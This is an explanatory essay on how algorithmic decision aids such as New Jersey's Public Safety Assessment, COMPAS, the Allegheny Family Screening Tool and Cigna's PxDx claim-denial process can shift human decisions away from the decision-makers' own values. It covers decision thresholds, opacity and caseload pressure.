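# When Algorithm-Aided Decisions Depart from the Decision-Maker's Own Values

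## What it means for an aided decision to depart from its maker's values

A decision aid is software that gives a person a score, a recommendation or advice and leaves the final decision to that person. Judges use such software to rule on bail, caseworkers to screen reports of child abuse, banks to make loans and doctors to choose whom to test. Large language models now give similar advice in ordinary prose. Whoever makes the decision remains responsible for it. Much of the debate about these aids concerns whether they help people predict more accurately. A separate question is whether people who decide with an aid still give liberty, safety, fairness or need the weight they would give them on reflection. Those weights are the decision-maker's own values, and an aided decision departs from them when the person weighs the considerations differently in making it.

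### A robbery charge in Newark

In November 2016 a man in Newark, New Jersey, told police that robbers had taken $25 from him and shot at him three times, without hitting anyone. Fingerprints on his car matched those of Hassan Travis, and the man later picked Travis out of a set of photographs. Prosecutors charged Travis with first-degree robbery, assault and gun offenses, and in June 2017 he turned himself in. *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court decision on his appeal and another man's, reports that pretrial staff then ran the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of committing a new crime. Travis had no convictions, pending charges or missed court dates, and he scored 1, the lowest possible, on both scales. The form nevertheless carried a recommendation against release, and the judge ordered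 him held until trial.

The software had not malfunctioned. The scores come from nine factors, such as age and earlier convictions. The recommendation comes from a separate set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, which combines the scores with the charge. Under those rules, a charge of first-degree robbery led to a recommendation against release whatever the scores. An official report that the court quoted describes the framework as driven by the charges and by "the risk that the criminal justice system is willing to tolerate". How much risk to tolerate is a value judgment, separate from any estimate of what Travis would do. The judge then made his or her own decision, considering the recommendation along with the violence of the offense, the fingerprints, Travis's short time in his job, his lack of family obligations and his motive to flee.

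The prediction (how likely is harm?), the recommendation (what should the judge do about it?) and the decision can each change without the others. New Jersey Courts (2022) announced in a directive that a new statute required pretrial staff to recommend against release for certain gun charges, though nobody's estimated risk had changed. Under the New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a first-degree robbery charge combined with a gun charge, as in Travis's case, determines the recommendation at the fourth step, and the scores are not used until the fifth. A judge may still release such a defendant but has to explain why.

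Predictions and decisions also need different tests. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, point out that a prediction can be checked against what later happened, whereas a decision has no such "ground truth". If Travis had been released, the court could have checked whether he came back, but no attendance record could show whether a small chance of his not coming back justified jailing him.

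### Where the line between release and detention falls

Decision theory gives that second question a precise form. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive it for a judge who must choose between release and jail. Suppose the judge thinks a defendant will do harm, by missing court or committing a crime, with probability p. There are two possible mistakes. Jailing someone who would have done no harm costs c1, and releasing someone who then does harm costs c2. The expected cost of release is p × c2, and the expected cost of detention is (1 − p) × c1. Detention is the less costly choice when

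p × c2 > (1 − p) × c1, which rearranges to p > c1 / (c1 + c2).

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. If a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention, then c1 = 1 and c2 = 3, and the threshold is 1/4, or 25%. At a risk of 20%, release has an expected loss of 0.6 and detention 0.8, so the judge releases. At 30%, release has an expected loss of 0.9 and detention 0.7, so the judge detains. The threshold depends only on the ratio of c2 to c1, so the ratio can also be worked out from the threshold. A judge who detains everyone above 10% is treating a harmful release as nine times as bad as a needless detention, whether or not the judge has ever thought of it that way. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a field study of the Public Safety Assessment, uses a ratio of two to one as an illustration, which would give a threshold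 of one third in this formula.

The same arithmetic applies to a loan. In an example from Scantamburlo and colleagues, a bank's cut-off depends on its profit from a repaid loan, its loss from a default and what the money could earn elsewhere. A bank that gains 20 on repayment, loses 80 on default and has no other use for the money should lend only to applicants with more than an 80% chance of repaying. If a higher interest rate raises the gain to 40, the cut-off falls to 67%, even though no applicant's predicted chance of repaying has changed.

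Even choosing a formula involves a value judgment. The two-cost version counts no harm in jailing a person who really would have offended. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) instead assigns the same harm to every detention, measured in crimes prevented, and supports detention only when the risk exceeds that amount. If a spell in jail is a third as bad as the crime it might prevent, the threshold is 33% on this version and 25% on the two-cost version. If the two are equally bad, the two-cost version sets the threshold at 50%, while the 2017 version never supports detention, however high the risk. The versions differ on whether the liberty of someone who would have offended counts for anything, which can't be settled with data about defendants.

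### Error and divergence

If a judge's own threshold for detention is 25% and a defendant's real risk is 15%, her values imply that she should release him. If she detains him after seeing an aid's output, her decision departs from those values.

She may have done so because the aid misled her about the facts. If it put the risk at 35% and she believed it, her values required detention, given that belief. This is a factual error, and a correct number would fix it. Something similar nearly happened to Jonathan Mercedes, the other defendant in the New Jersey Supreme Court ruling. His second assessment scored him 5 and 6, partly because it wrongly counted charges from a shooting as already pending when he allegedly committed a drug offense. Police had arrested him for both on the same day, and a wrong arrest date on the complaint may have caused the mistake. The trial judge noticed the problem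 and declined to rely on the recommendation. The higher court agreed with him on this point but sent the case back over others.

Or she may have believed, correctly, that the risk was 15%, and detained him anyway because, with the recommendation "no release" in front of her, she acted as if her threshold were 10%. She went from treating a harmful release as three times as bad as a needless detention to treating it as nine times as bad. McLaughlin and Spiess model one way this could happen, in which the decision-maker's threshold shifts with the recommendation.

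The remaining possibility is that a consideration drops out altogether. A different defendant has a 30% risk and looks after a small child alone. On reflection, the judge would say that jailing this woman needlessly is twice as bad as jailing most people needlessly. That makes c1 = 2 and raises the threshold to 40%, so the judge should release her. If the judge doesn't think of the child because the form doesn't mention children, the threshold stays at 25% and the judge detains her. This error is harder to see in averages than a shifted threshold, because it harms only the people the consideration concerned, while a shifted threshold affects every defendant whose risk falls between the old threshold and the new one.

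Judges in New Jersey have both remembered and overlooked factors relevant to detention. In a 2017 appeal published by the New Jersey Courts, a trial judge had refused detention by a narrow margin because the assessment did not take into account that the defendant was eight weeks pregnant and would need care in jail. The defendant in Justia's *New Jersey v. S.N* (2018) was charged with sexually assaulting a child. Like Travis, he had the lowest scores and a recommendation against release. The judge detained him, giving "great weight" to a list of points that included the charge, the possible sentence and the recommendation. The state's highest court held that the judge had failed to consider all the relevant factors, including the defendant's own characteristics. The recommendation did not necessarily cause this failure, since so grave a charge could have caused it alone. The ruling also does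 not show that the decision departed from the judge's own values, because the court measured it against the law and the judge might, on reflection, have stood by it.

Shifted thresholds and dropped considerations count as divergence, but a bad risk estimate does not, however much damage it does. A study that measures only predictive accuracy will therefore miss divergence completely. Suppose two judges face the same hundred defendants and both know that each defendant has a 15% risk. A judge who detains at a threshold of 25% releases all of them and can expect 15 harmful releases. A judge with a 10% threshold detains all of them and can expect 85 needless detentions. Their predictions are equally good. If a needless detention counts as one unit of harm and a harmful release as three, the first judge's mistakes add up to 45 units and the second's to 85. If a harmful release counts as nine,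 the first judge's total rises to 135 and the second's stays at 85. Which judge did better therefore depends entirely on how the two mistakes are weighted. Counting correct decisions does not avoid this problem, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which implies a threshold of 50%.

Green and Chen (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that comparing decisions made with and without an aid also leaves the reason for any difference unclear. They cite an experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. The judges may have changed their estimates of the risk or given risk more weight, and the sentences alone cannot show which. To tell these apart, researchers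 must separately measure how risky people thought each case was, which Green and Chen set out to do in their own two-stage experiment on bail and loans.

### Whose values

Several people have a stake in how an official weighs a case, and they may disagree. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a public employment service. Politicians or regulators, the strategic decision-makers, choose an algorithm that predicts each job seeker's chance of finding work and recommends, say, a training course. They have aims for society as a whole, such as lower unemployment or fairer access to training. The caseworker, the practical decision-maker, reviews the recommendation and decides what the job seeker gets. Caseworkers can consider information the algorithm never receives. They may also reject the strategic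 aims or not know them.

Changing very few decisions can replace the strategic decision-maker's values with the practical one's. Tschiatschek and colleagues trained classifiers on a standard set of 506 housing records, with two fairness aims weighted 0.5 and 0.25, and found that a wide range of other weightings would have produced the same decisions in all but 1% of cases. The test involved no caseworkers, so the size of the effect at a real employment office is unknown, but the same reasoning applies there. An overseer who can alter one case in a hundred can turn the outcome of one set of priorities into that of another.

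New Jersey's legislature presumed release for every charge except murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. A majority of the committee that drafted the court rules wanted to add more charges to those exceptions, partly to save judges' time and avoid long hearings. When the statute did not add them, the committee proposed a rule that let judges treat a recommendation against release as enough evidence to detain, and the court adopted it. Justice Barry Albin's concurring opinion in the 2018 ruling pointed out that the framework recommended detention for charges on which the statute presumed release. The court rewrote the rule so that a recommendation based only on the charge could no longer justify detention by itself, unless the statute already presumed detention for that charge. Before that change, a judge who followed the recommendation in a robbery case was acting on the judiciary's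 priorities and arguably against the legislature's. The judge's own priorities could have differed from both.

The debate over aided decisions mainly concerns the values of the person who decides the case. That person answers for the result, and public arguments for these tools rely on that person's judgment. In a brochure, the New Jersey Courts assure readers that judges still make the decision and merely have new data to help them. If the aid has quietly changed what judges weigh, that assurance is false even when every score is right. A caseworker who ignores the agency's aims creates a management problem, and a judge who ignores the statute makes a legal error, but both may still be faithful to their own values.

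Being faithful to one's own values is not always good. Green and Chen cite evidence that judges who use risk assessments often treat Black defendants more harshly than similar white ones. Tschiatschek and colleagues note that prejudice can lead a caseworker to undo a correction that the algorithm was meant to make. Some of these officials would disown the pattern if they saw it, and an aid that removed it would bring their decisions closer to their values. For officials who would not disown it, the same aid causes a divergence that the people they judge should welcome. "Divergence" is therefore a descriptive term, and whether a divergence is regrettable depends on the values the aid overrides.

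### Finding out what someone's values are

To show that a decision departed from its maker's values, a researcher needs an independent record of those values, and the obvious way to get one is to ask. Monahan and Silver (2003), in *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, observed that nearly everyone agreed the threshold was a matter of policy, but nobody had asked policy makers where they would put it. They therefore asked 26 judges at what level of risk they would commit a person to short-term psychiatric care as a danger to others. But people may have no stable number to report. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* studied how people judge the risk of violence in mental health law and found that the probabilities participants gave depended heavily on the form of the response scale. Forensic clinicians showed the same pattern. If a person's stated threshold can change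 with the questionnaire, a change in it is poor evidence of an aid's influence. Tschiatschek and colleagues also doubt that people can fully put their most basic values into words.

Instead of using a questionnaire, a researcher can infer the weights from what people decide without an aid, but this method has its own problems. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) addresses two of them in bail data. Judges respond to things that the files do not record, and nobody observes what would have happened if the judge had decided differently. A judge who detains a man whose file suggests a 15% risk may have a low threshold, or may have seen something in the courtroom that raised the estimated risk to 40%. In the housing simulation, quite different weightings produced almost the same decisions, so a record of decisions will fit many sets of values. Unaided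 choices can also reflect haste or prejudice that the person would reject on reflection.

That last worry is why people should judge on reflection. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, start from the American constitutional test, which lets the state detain a person when its interest in safety "outweighs" the person's liberty but gives no guidance on how to balance the two. They asked survey respondents to imagine themselves as both the detainee and the crime victim, an exercise modeled on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society. The median respondent judged one day in jail to be as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Even in the highest-risk group of one widely used tool, only 2.5% of defendants were rearrested for a violent offense within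 a month, so a court would have to jail forty of them for that month to prevent one such offense. By the respondents' weights, this would do far more harm than it prevented.

Courts make such trade-offs daily. Stevenson and Mayson think the most likely explanation is that the system discounts the welfare of the accused. They may be right, but the survey does not establish that any particular judge has departed from their own values, because it measured what members of the public would least like to suffer, not what judges believe their duty requires. People may also still disagree after reflection. Pilot studies in *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?* asked people to choose between three days of involuntary hospitalization and an attack by someone with a knife. Most chose the hospital, but a substantial minority preferred the attack. A long exercise in reflection may also shape the values it is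 supposed to uncover.

In practice, many experiments settle for a comparison group that decides without the aid and treat its weights as the baseline. This can show that an aid changed how people weigh a case, but whether it moved them away from their own values or toward them is harder to show. Five views compete to explain what happens. The first is that a judge who cannot see what went into a score cannot tell which of her own concerns it already covers and which it leaves out. The second is that a caseworker with many files and a few minutes for each will accept the answer on the screen because weighing the case afresh would take longer. The third is that an official who overrules a recommendation and turns out wrong is blamed more than one who made a mistake by following it. The fourth is that the score changes what people weigh by putting a number on risk and none on liberty or need.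 The fifth is that the aid is not the main cause, because people left to their own judgment stray further from what they value, often when they override the software.

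## The view that hidden reasoning is the cause

Suppose a judge wants to go easy on a nineteen-year-old because of his age, but the form in front of her reads "high risk". She can't tell that most of the risk comes from his age. She takes some time off the sentence for his youth and adds more for the risk, so she ends up punishing him for being young while believing she has excused him for it. The output is opaque to her, meaning she can't see which factors produced it or how much each counted. People who blame opacity for divergence hold that nobody can correct for a factor they can't see. On their account, the judge's values are intact and she applies them conscientiously, but she misunderstands what the number includes.

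### Youth as an excuse and as a risk

Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) develop this argument in detail in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*. They begin with American law, which often treats youth as a reason for leniency. Every state has juvenile courts. The US Supreme Court has barred the death penalty and mandatory life without parole for juveniles, partly because it considers them less blameworthy, and several states extend more lenient sentencing rules to people in their early twenties. But young people also commit more crime. The impulsiveness that makes a nineteen-year-old less blameworthy also makes him more likely to reoffend. A judge who cares about both blame and public safety therefore has one reason to shorten his sentence and another to lengthen it. Stevenson and Slobogin accept that she may weigh these reasons against each other, and insist only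 that she can never treat his youth as making him more blameworthy.

A risk score covers one side of this. It predicts reoffending, so a defendant's youth raises it, and the judge has to account for the other side herself. To do that properly, she needs to know how much of the score comes from youth.

The wording of the label adds to the problem, because "high risk of violence" sounds like a judgment of character, and courts often treat character as part of what a person deserves. Stevenson and Slobogin imagine two defendants. James is 18 and faces a marijuana charge, with another marijuana charge pending and one missed court date. Carl is 40, faces a charge of aggravated assault, and has served two years in prison, with convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. The two could well get the same score for violence, though James's would mostly reflect his age and Carl's would reflect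 what he has done. A judge who sees the same label on both may think equally badly of them.

Some invented numbers show how the reversal works. Suppose a judge starts at 24 months for an offense, adds a month for each point of risk that comes from the defendant's record, and subtracts six months if the defendant is under 21. She doesn't think anyone should serve extra time because of their age. Two men with equally bad records come before her. The 40-year-old has a risk score of 4, all from his record. The 19-year-old has a risk score of 14, with 4 points from his record and 10 from his age. By her values, the older man should get 28 months (24 + 4) and the younger man 22 (24 + 4 − 6).

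The form shows her only the totals, and she assumes that they reflect the men's records. She gives the older man 28 months and the younger man 32 (24 + 14 − 6). She meant the younger man's age to shorten his sentence by six months, but it added four. In court she could still truthfully say that she had taken six months off for his youth.

The score may be accurate. The younger man may really be that much more likely to reoffend, so a better prediction would not help the judge. Learning that age is one of the factors would not be enough either. If she guesses that it accounts for 5 of his 14 points, she arrives at 27 months, which is still five months too long. Stevenson and Slobogin suggest that courts should at least see the three factors that contributed most to each score. That would alert her to the problem but would not give her the figure she needs. For tools with a dozen inputs or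 fewer, they think courts could see the points for every factor, which would give her that figure.

A different judge might believe that danger to the public justifies extra months whatever its cause. For her, 32 months is the right sentence and the hidden factor has done no harm. But if she also concludes from the label that the young man has a bad character, and adds five months for that, those months go against her values too.

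### How heavily COMPAS counts age

The argument matters in practice only if real tools give age a lot of weight. Stevenson and Slobogin checked this for COMPAS, a risk assessment whose developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. They measured how well seven factors explained the variation in the violence scores of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, which the news outlet ProPublica had obtained through a public records request. Age alone explained 57% of the variation, the current charge and criminal history together about 20%, and gender and race about 10%. Adding age to a model that already included the other six factors explained a further 48% of the variation, while no other factor added more than 5%.

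Scores fell steeply between the ages of 18 and 30, and 18-year-olds scored on average twice as high as 40-year-olds. That ratio depends on where the scale's zero is, because the raw scores run from about −5 to 0 and Stevenson and Slobogin added five to make them positive. It does not mean that an 18-year-old is twice as likely to commit a violent crime. Similarly, the 57% describes how scores differ across the whole group. Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the "black box"*, a summary for the Prison Policy Initiative, writes that roughly 60% of the score is attributable to age, but nobody can tell from the group figure how much of James's score is due to his being 18.

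Some of the apparent effect of age may also come from things that go along with youth but were not in the data, such as unemployment. Stevenson and Slobogin answer that this makes little practical difference, because young people get the higher scores either way. That is true of the scores, but a judge who wants to make an allowance for youth and not for unemployment would still need to know which one raised the score.

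Age alone explains 27% of the variation in the COMPAS score for reoffending of any kind. It explains more of the variation in the score for violent reoffending, which has a more damning name.

Published formulas can weight age just as heavily. In the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that New Jersey used for Hassan Travis, being 18 adds as many points to one of the scores as three or more earlier convictions for violence. On Virginia's sentencing worksheets for fraud and larceny, being 18 rather than 50 adds 21 points, while three or more adult felony convictions add 15. Any judge can look this up, but few seem to know their tool well. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a survey of Virginia judges by John Monahan and colleagues, in which only 29% called themselves "very familiar" with the tool and 22% were "unfamiliar" or "slightly familiar". *Risk and Resources* (Metz, Monahan and colleagues,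 2019) also found that some Virginia judges knew nothing about how the tool worked or the evidence behind it. Opposition to the idea does not explain this, since a strong majority of Virginia judges in *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* agreed that sentencing eligible offenders should include some consideration of the risk of reoffending.

This evidence shows that age can dominate a score and that many judges would not know it, but not that any judge has blamed a defendant for his youth. How Virginia's judges sentenced young defendants is a separate question. Stevenson and Slobogin rely on the language of court opinions and on legal scholars, not on an experiment, for the step from "high risk" to "bad character".

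But they also cite Jaejong Wu and Cassia Spohn's review of about 60 studies. Younger offenders received longer sentences in 57% of the studies, and older offenders did in 40%. If a judge already thinks young offenders should be punished more severely, a score that lengthens their sentences does not lead her away from her values.

Judges can make the same mistake without software, when nothing is hidden from them. In *Huckaby v. Florida*, a 1977 case that Stevenson and Slobogin discuss, the trial court found that a murderer was seriously mentally ill, which the law counted in his favor. It sentenced him to death anyway, partly because the killing was gruesome. Florida's highest court reversed the sentence because the gruesomeness was a result of the illness. The trial court had counted the illness both for and against the man's blameworthiness.

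### Where the opacity comes from

A judge may not know what went into a score because the company keeps it secret, because nobody can follow the calculation, because the screen shows only the result, or because no one has trained her to read it. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

The best-known case about secrecy is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentencing report included three COMPAS risk scores, each on a scale of 1 to 10, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five of supervision.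 Loomis appealed, partly on the ground that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a formula that Northpointe treated as a trade secret.

Loomis could at least check the inputs, because the report listed 21 questions and answers, including how many times police had arrested him (12). Nobody in the courtroom knew how the tool weighted them. The two sides could not even agree on whether it counted being male as a risk or merely compared men with other men. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a concurring opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. They had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief on the tool, over Abrahamson's dissent.

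The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores are not the deciding factor. It also required reports containing the scores to include written cautions, including one that the company has not disclosed how it weighs the factors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

A judge who reads that caution learns that something is hidden, but not what. She can trust every score a little less, but then she discounts Carl's as well as James's. The opinion also quotes a more useful warning from Wisconsin's corrections department, which explains that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even with no violent offense. A judge could act on that warning, but the court did not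 include it in the required cautions.

Disclosure would help a lot with COMPAS, which according to Stevenson and Slobogin is not a product of machine learning, but much less with a neural network. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish systems that companies choose to keep secret from systems whose inner workings even their developers cannot understand. If a court ordered a company to publish everything about a system of the second kind, the judge would still not understand how it works.

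Virginia has the opposite problem. Its worksheets are public and require only addition, but judges learn how a score was calculated only if they ask. Training would help, as would a form that showed the largest contributions next to the total.

### What a hidden factor takes away

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, explains why opacity reduces people's control even when a system is accurate and fair. Vaassen defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp what causes its outputs. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first while holding everything else fixed would change the second. So knowing why a company rejected an application means knowing what would have got it accepted. People who cannot explain an output therefore don't know how to change it.

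Vaassen's example is GOV-1, an imaginary system that picks candidates for government jobs more reliably than any panel of humans. Applicants can appeal, and they trust the system, but nobody can tell them how it weighs their answers. One applicant gives up a student union post to take an extra math course, which may ruin her chances. Nobody has treated her unfairly, but she has lost some of her ability to plan her life.

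Vaassen is writing about the people affected by decisions, but the argument also applies to the person deciding. The judge wants to respond to the score in the right way when she sentences, rather than to change it. For that, she needs to know whether this man would still have scored high if he were forty. If he would, the score reflects his record and she can count it in full; otherwise, much of it reflects his youth. Without the answer, she can't control how his age affects the sentence she imposes.

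Baum and colleagues make a related argument that a person has to know enough about what she is doing to deserve blame for it. They imagine Herbert, a human resources manager, whose software ranks April, a Black woman, last among the applicants, perhaps because of her race. If Herbert follows the ranking without knowing this, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. Similarly, the judge in the sentencing example chose 32 months without choosing to punish youth. Baum and colleagues also point out that someone who has facts the software lacks may still be unable to combine them with its output, because she doesn't know what the software has already taken into account.

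Critics reply that human advisers are opaque as well. Nobody knows what goes on in a hiring committee member's brain, yet people are usually satisfied with an explanation such as "the references were weak". Vaassen agrees that people don't need the inner details, and notes that a list of which nodes fired in a network would be useless to a rejected applicant. People need to know which changes in the input reliably change the output, and researchers can often find this out by varying the inputs, without examining the system's internals. But human advisers can also answer questions, which a bar chart can't do. A judge can ask a probation officer, for example, whether he would be as worried about a forty-year-old with the same record.

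### Guessing at scores in Allegheny County

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have tried to answer such questions on their own. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. The county's Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses administrative records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that the child will end up in foster care within two years. The county has published a good deal about the model but deliberately told its own staff very little, because the designers and administrators worried that workers would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. The workers' screens showed either a number or a message about whether the case required investigation.

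So the workers experimented by making a game of predicting scores and by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Many of their conclusions were right. They worked out that repeated reports raise the score, and they discounted high scores when they thought parents in a custody fight had been reporting each other.

They also misjudged how some factors affected the score. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect, then re-ran a case with new allegations and saw the score go up. Workers generally believed that more people on a report meant a higher score. This is true of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but having more children on a report lowers the score. A screener who marks down a high score because the family has many children is therefore correcting in the wrong direction. The judge came to add months for youth in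 the same way, except that the screener knows there is something to correct for and has guessed whether it raises or lowers the score.

A study of thirteen workers at one agency cannot show how common such mistakes are, and the researchers did not measure whether decisions departed from the workers' own values. But the study gives a reason to distrust people who say a score did not influence them. One screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched that screener switch from closing a case to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, though it was not high enough to make investigation mandatory. In *Loomis*, the trial judge said afterward that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the higher court relied on that statement. The judge may have been right, but the statement is weak evidence that COMPAS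 made no difference.

Workers wanted to know more about how the tool arrived at its score. One said they would pay more attention to the score if they knew this, and another asked to see the top three influences on it, which Stevenson and Slobogin also recommend showing. Experiments can test whether such explanations improve people's decisions.

The score was clear to them in one important respect, though. They knew that it predicted removal from the home within two years, whereas they were trying to judge whether a child was safe now. Some disregarded it for that reason. Others were willing to consider the longer term but, even knowing exactly what the score measured, couldn't tell how much it should count alongside an immediate danger, or the lack of one.

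Knowing the factors helps only someone who can adjust for them and is free to do so. The rules that produced the recommendation against releasing Hassan Travis were available to the court, and anyone who read them could see that the charge had outweighed the lowest possible scores. In Allegheny County, supervisors who wanted to close a case with a score of 18 or more had to use an override process, and staff believed the county's analysts were watching how often they did so. One worker described reports in which the allegation was minor, nobody saw a present danger to the child, and the high score came from other information in the family's records. The worker understood where the score came from and disagreed with it. Screeners would ask whether they had to send such a case for investigation anyway, and the worker would talk it through with them, because "you don't want to be accused of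 not using the tool".

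## The view that time pressure and case volume are the cause

A doctor who reviews claims for an insurer may know why the software flagged a claim, disagree with the reason and have the authority to pay. She may still sign the denial because a hundred more claims are waiting. On this view, she departs from her own values because accepting the recommendation is much faster than weighing the case herself.

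On this view, a reviewer who is short of time ends up using the weights built into the recommendation instead of her own, even if she neither trusts the software nor fears her boss. To weigh the case herself, she would have to find out which considerations it raises, including any that the form leaves out, and decide how much each should count. The recommendation comes with that work already done, well or badly, and rejecting it often means extra work, such as writing down reasons or phoning someone. The view also implies that publishing the formula would change little, because she wouldn't have time to read it.

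### Settling for an acceptable answer

Herbert Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions, argued in 1947 that administrators "satisfice". As Snow (2021) explains in *From satisficing to artificing*, they look at the facts they can get in the time they have, then use intuition to reach a decision that is satisfactory but not necessarily the best.

A recommendation can change which satisfactory answer a person reaches first. Suppose a caseworker can close a report of neglect, offer the family help or open an investigation. Given an hour, she would offer help, because she thinks investigations frighten families and should be a last resort. But she has five minutes, and the software recommends an investigation. She asks herself whether investigating would be defensible, decides that it would, and opens one. She has made no factual mistake and could justify her decision, but offering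 help would have fit her values better.

Michael Lipsky, a political scientist, wrote about "street-level bureaucrats", officials such as social workers and police officers who deal with the public directly. They have too many cases to give each the attention it deserves, so they simplify and turn decisions into routines. A caseworker might treat every complaint from an ex-partner as spite. Lipsky also thought that such workers lower their idea of what the job can achieve, which makes it easier to live with doing it badly. This makes divergence between decisions and values harder to find, because after ten years of rushed decisions, a caseworker's values may have changed, and her decisions may match the ones she holds now.

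Simon and Lipsky developed these ideas before today's decision aids existed. Overloaded people cut corners with or without an aid, so an aid is responsible only for the difference between the old shortcut and the new one. A shared recommendation replaces shortcuts that workers chose themselves, and that varied from one worker to the next, with a single shortcut that someone else chose.

### Repetition and reliance

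Having little time for each case is a different problem from having many cases. A judge who has three minutes for a single bail hearing is short of time. A reviewer with 48 cases and ten minutes for each has enough time, but her attention may have lapsed by the fortieth case. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Reviewing recommendations is similar when nearly all of them are fine. More time per case would not help a reviewer whose attention has lapsed, though shorter shifts might. Experiments can vary time per case and shift length separately.

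Even someone who never tires can learn to rely on a tool. Suppose a reviewer would change two of every hundred recommendations on reflection. Checking all hundred at ten minutes each takes 1,000 minutes, or more than eight hours for each decision she changes, so after a few weeks skimming looks sensible to her.

She also learns more from experience about whether the tool gets the facts right than about whether it weighs them well. Someone may complain if it confuses two patients, but if it gives too little weight to a patient's pain, nothing that happens later will prove it wrong. She may come to trust its weighing because it usually gets the facts right.

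### What a queue leaves time for

Suppose a reviewer works an eight-hour day, or 480 minutes, with no meetings or breaks. A real review takes her ten minutes, and accepting a recommendation without one takes a minute. If she has to clear 120 cases, she can review 40 of them (400 minutes) and must accept the recommendations for the other 80 without review (80 minutes).

| Cases per day | Cases she can really review | Share |
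|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | 100% |
| 84 | 44 | 52% |
| 120 | 40 | 33% |
| 300 | 20 | 7% |
| 480 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose that she would change one recommendation in ten if she reviewed each one properly, half because the facts are wrong and half because she weighs the considerations differently. In a queue of 120, that makes six of each. If she reviews 40 cases at random, she can expect to catch two of each and miss four of each. Four decisions a day then depart from her values and another four rest on wrong facts, and her record of approvals would not show which decisions were which.

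She wouldn't choose cases to review at random. If she could spot the difficult ones at a glance, 40 reviews would be plenty. The argument therefore depends on whether the cases she would weigh differently look unusual on the screen. A request for a very expensive drug does, but a patient who is the only person looking after a disabled husband looks like everyone else unless the form includes a question about caregiving.

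She might also approve of her own haste. A doctor who signs denials of vitamin D tests unread because she thinks her time is better spent on cancer treatment is acting on her priorities. Her speed alone therefore doesn't show divergence. We also need some reason to think that she would have decided differently with more time, and that she would have thought the time worth spending.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

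In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. A process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks each bill against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers that treatment necessary. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the company's doctors sign the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One of them, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 in January and February.

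There were about 40 working days in those two months, so Dopke denied roughly 3,000 claims a day. If she had spent eight hours a day on ten-minute reviews, she could have examined 48 claims a day, or 1.6% of them. Reviewing all her denials properly would have taken 63 full-time doctors. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the denials would have taken her about an hour a day.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". On its website, it says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks with PxDx, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Patients have already had the treatment, and their doctors can appeal or resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, in the trade outlet Becker's, reports Cigna's account that a physician reviews the mismatched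 claims individually, receiving no more than 50 at a time. Both sides describe batches of up to 50 but disagree about what the doctor does with them. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped develop PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended this as efficient because manual review would mean hiring many more doctors.

Opacity can't explain much here, because the software only matches codes against a published policy. But there is little evidence that the doctors acted against their own values. Two former Cigna doctors called the system unfair to patients and complained that the claims lacked basic information such as race and gender. Dopke and two other doctors named in the article did not respond to the reporters. Some of them may have agreed with Muney that the company had a right to deny these claims.

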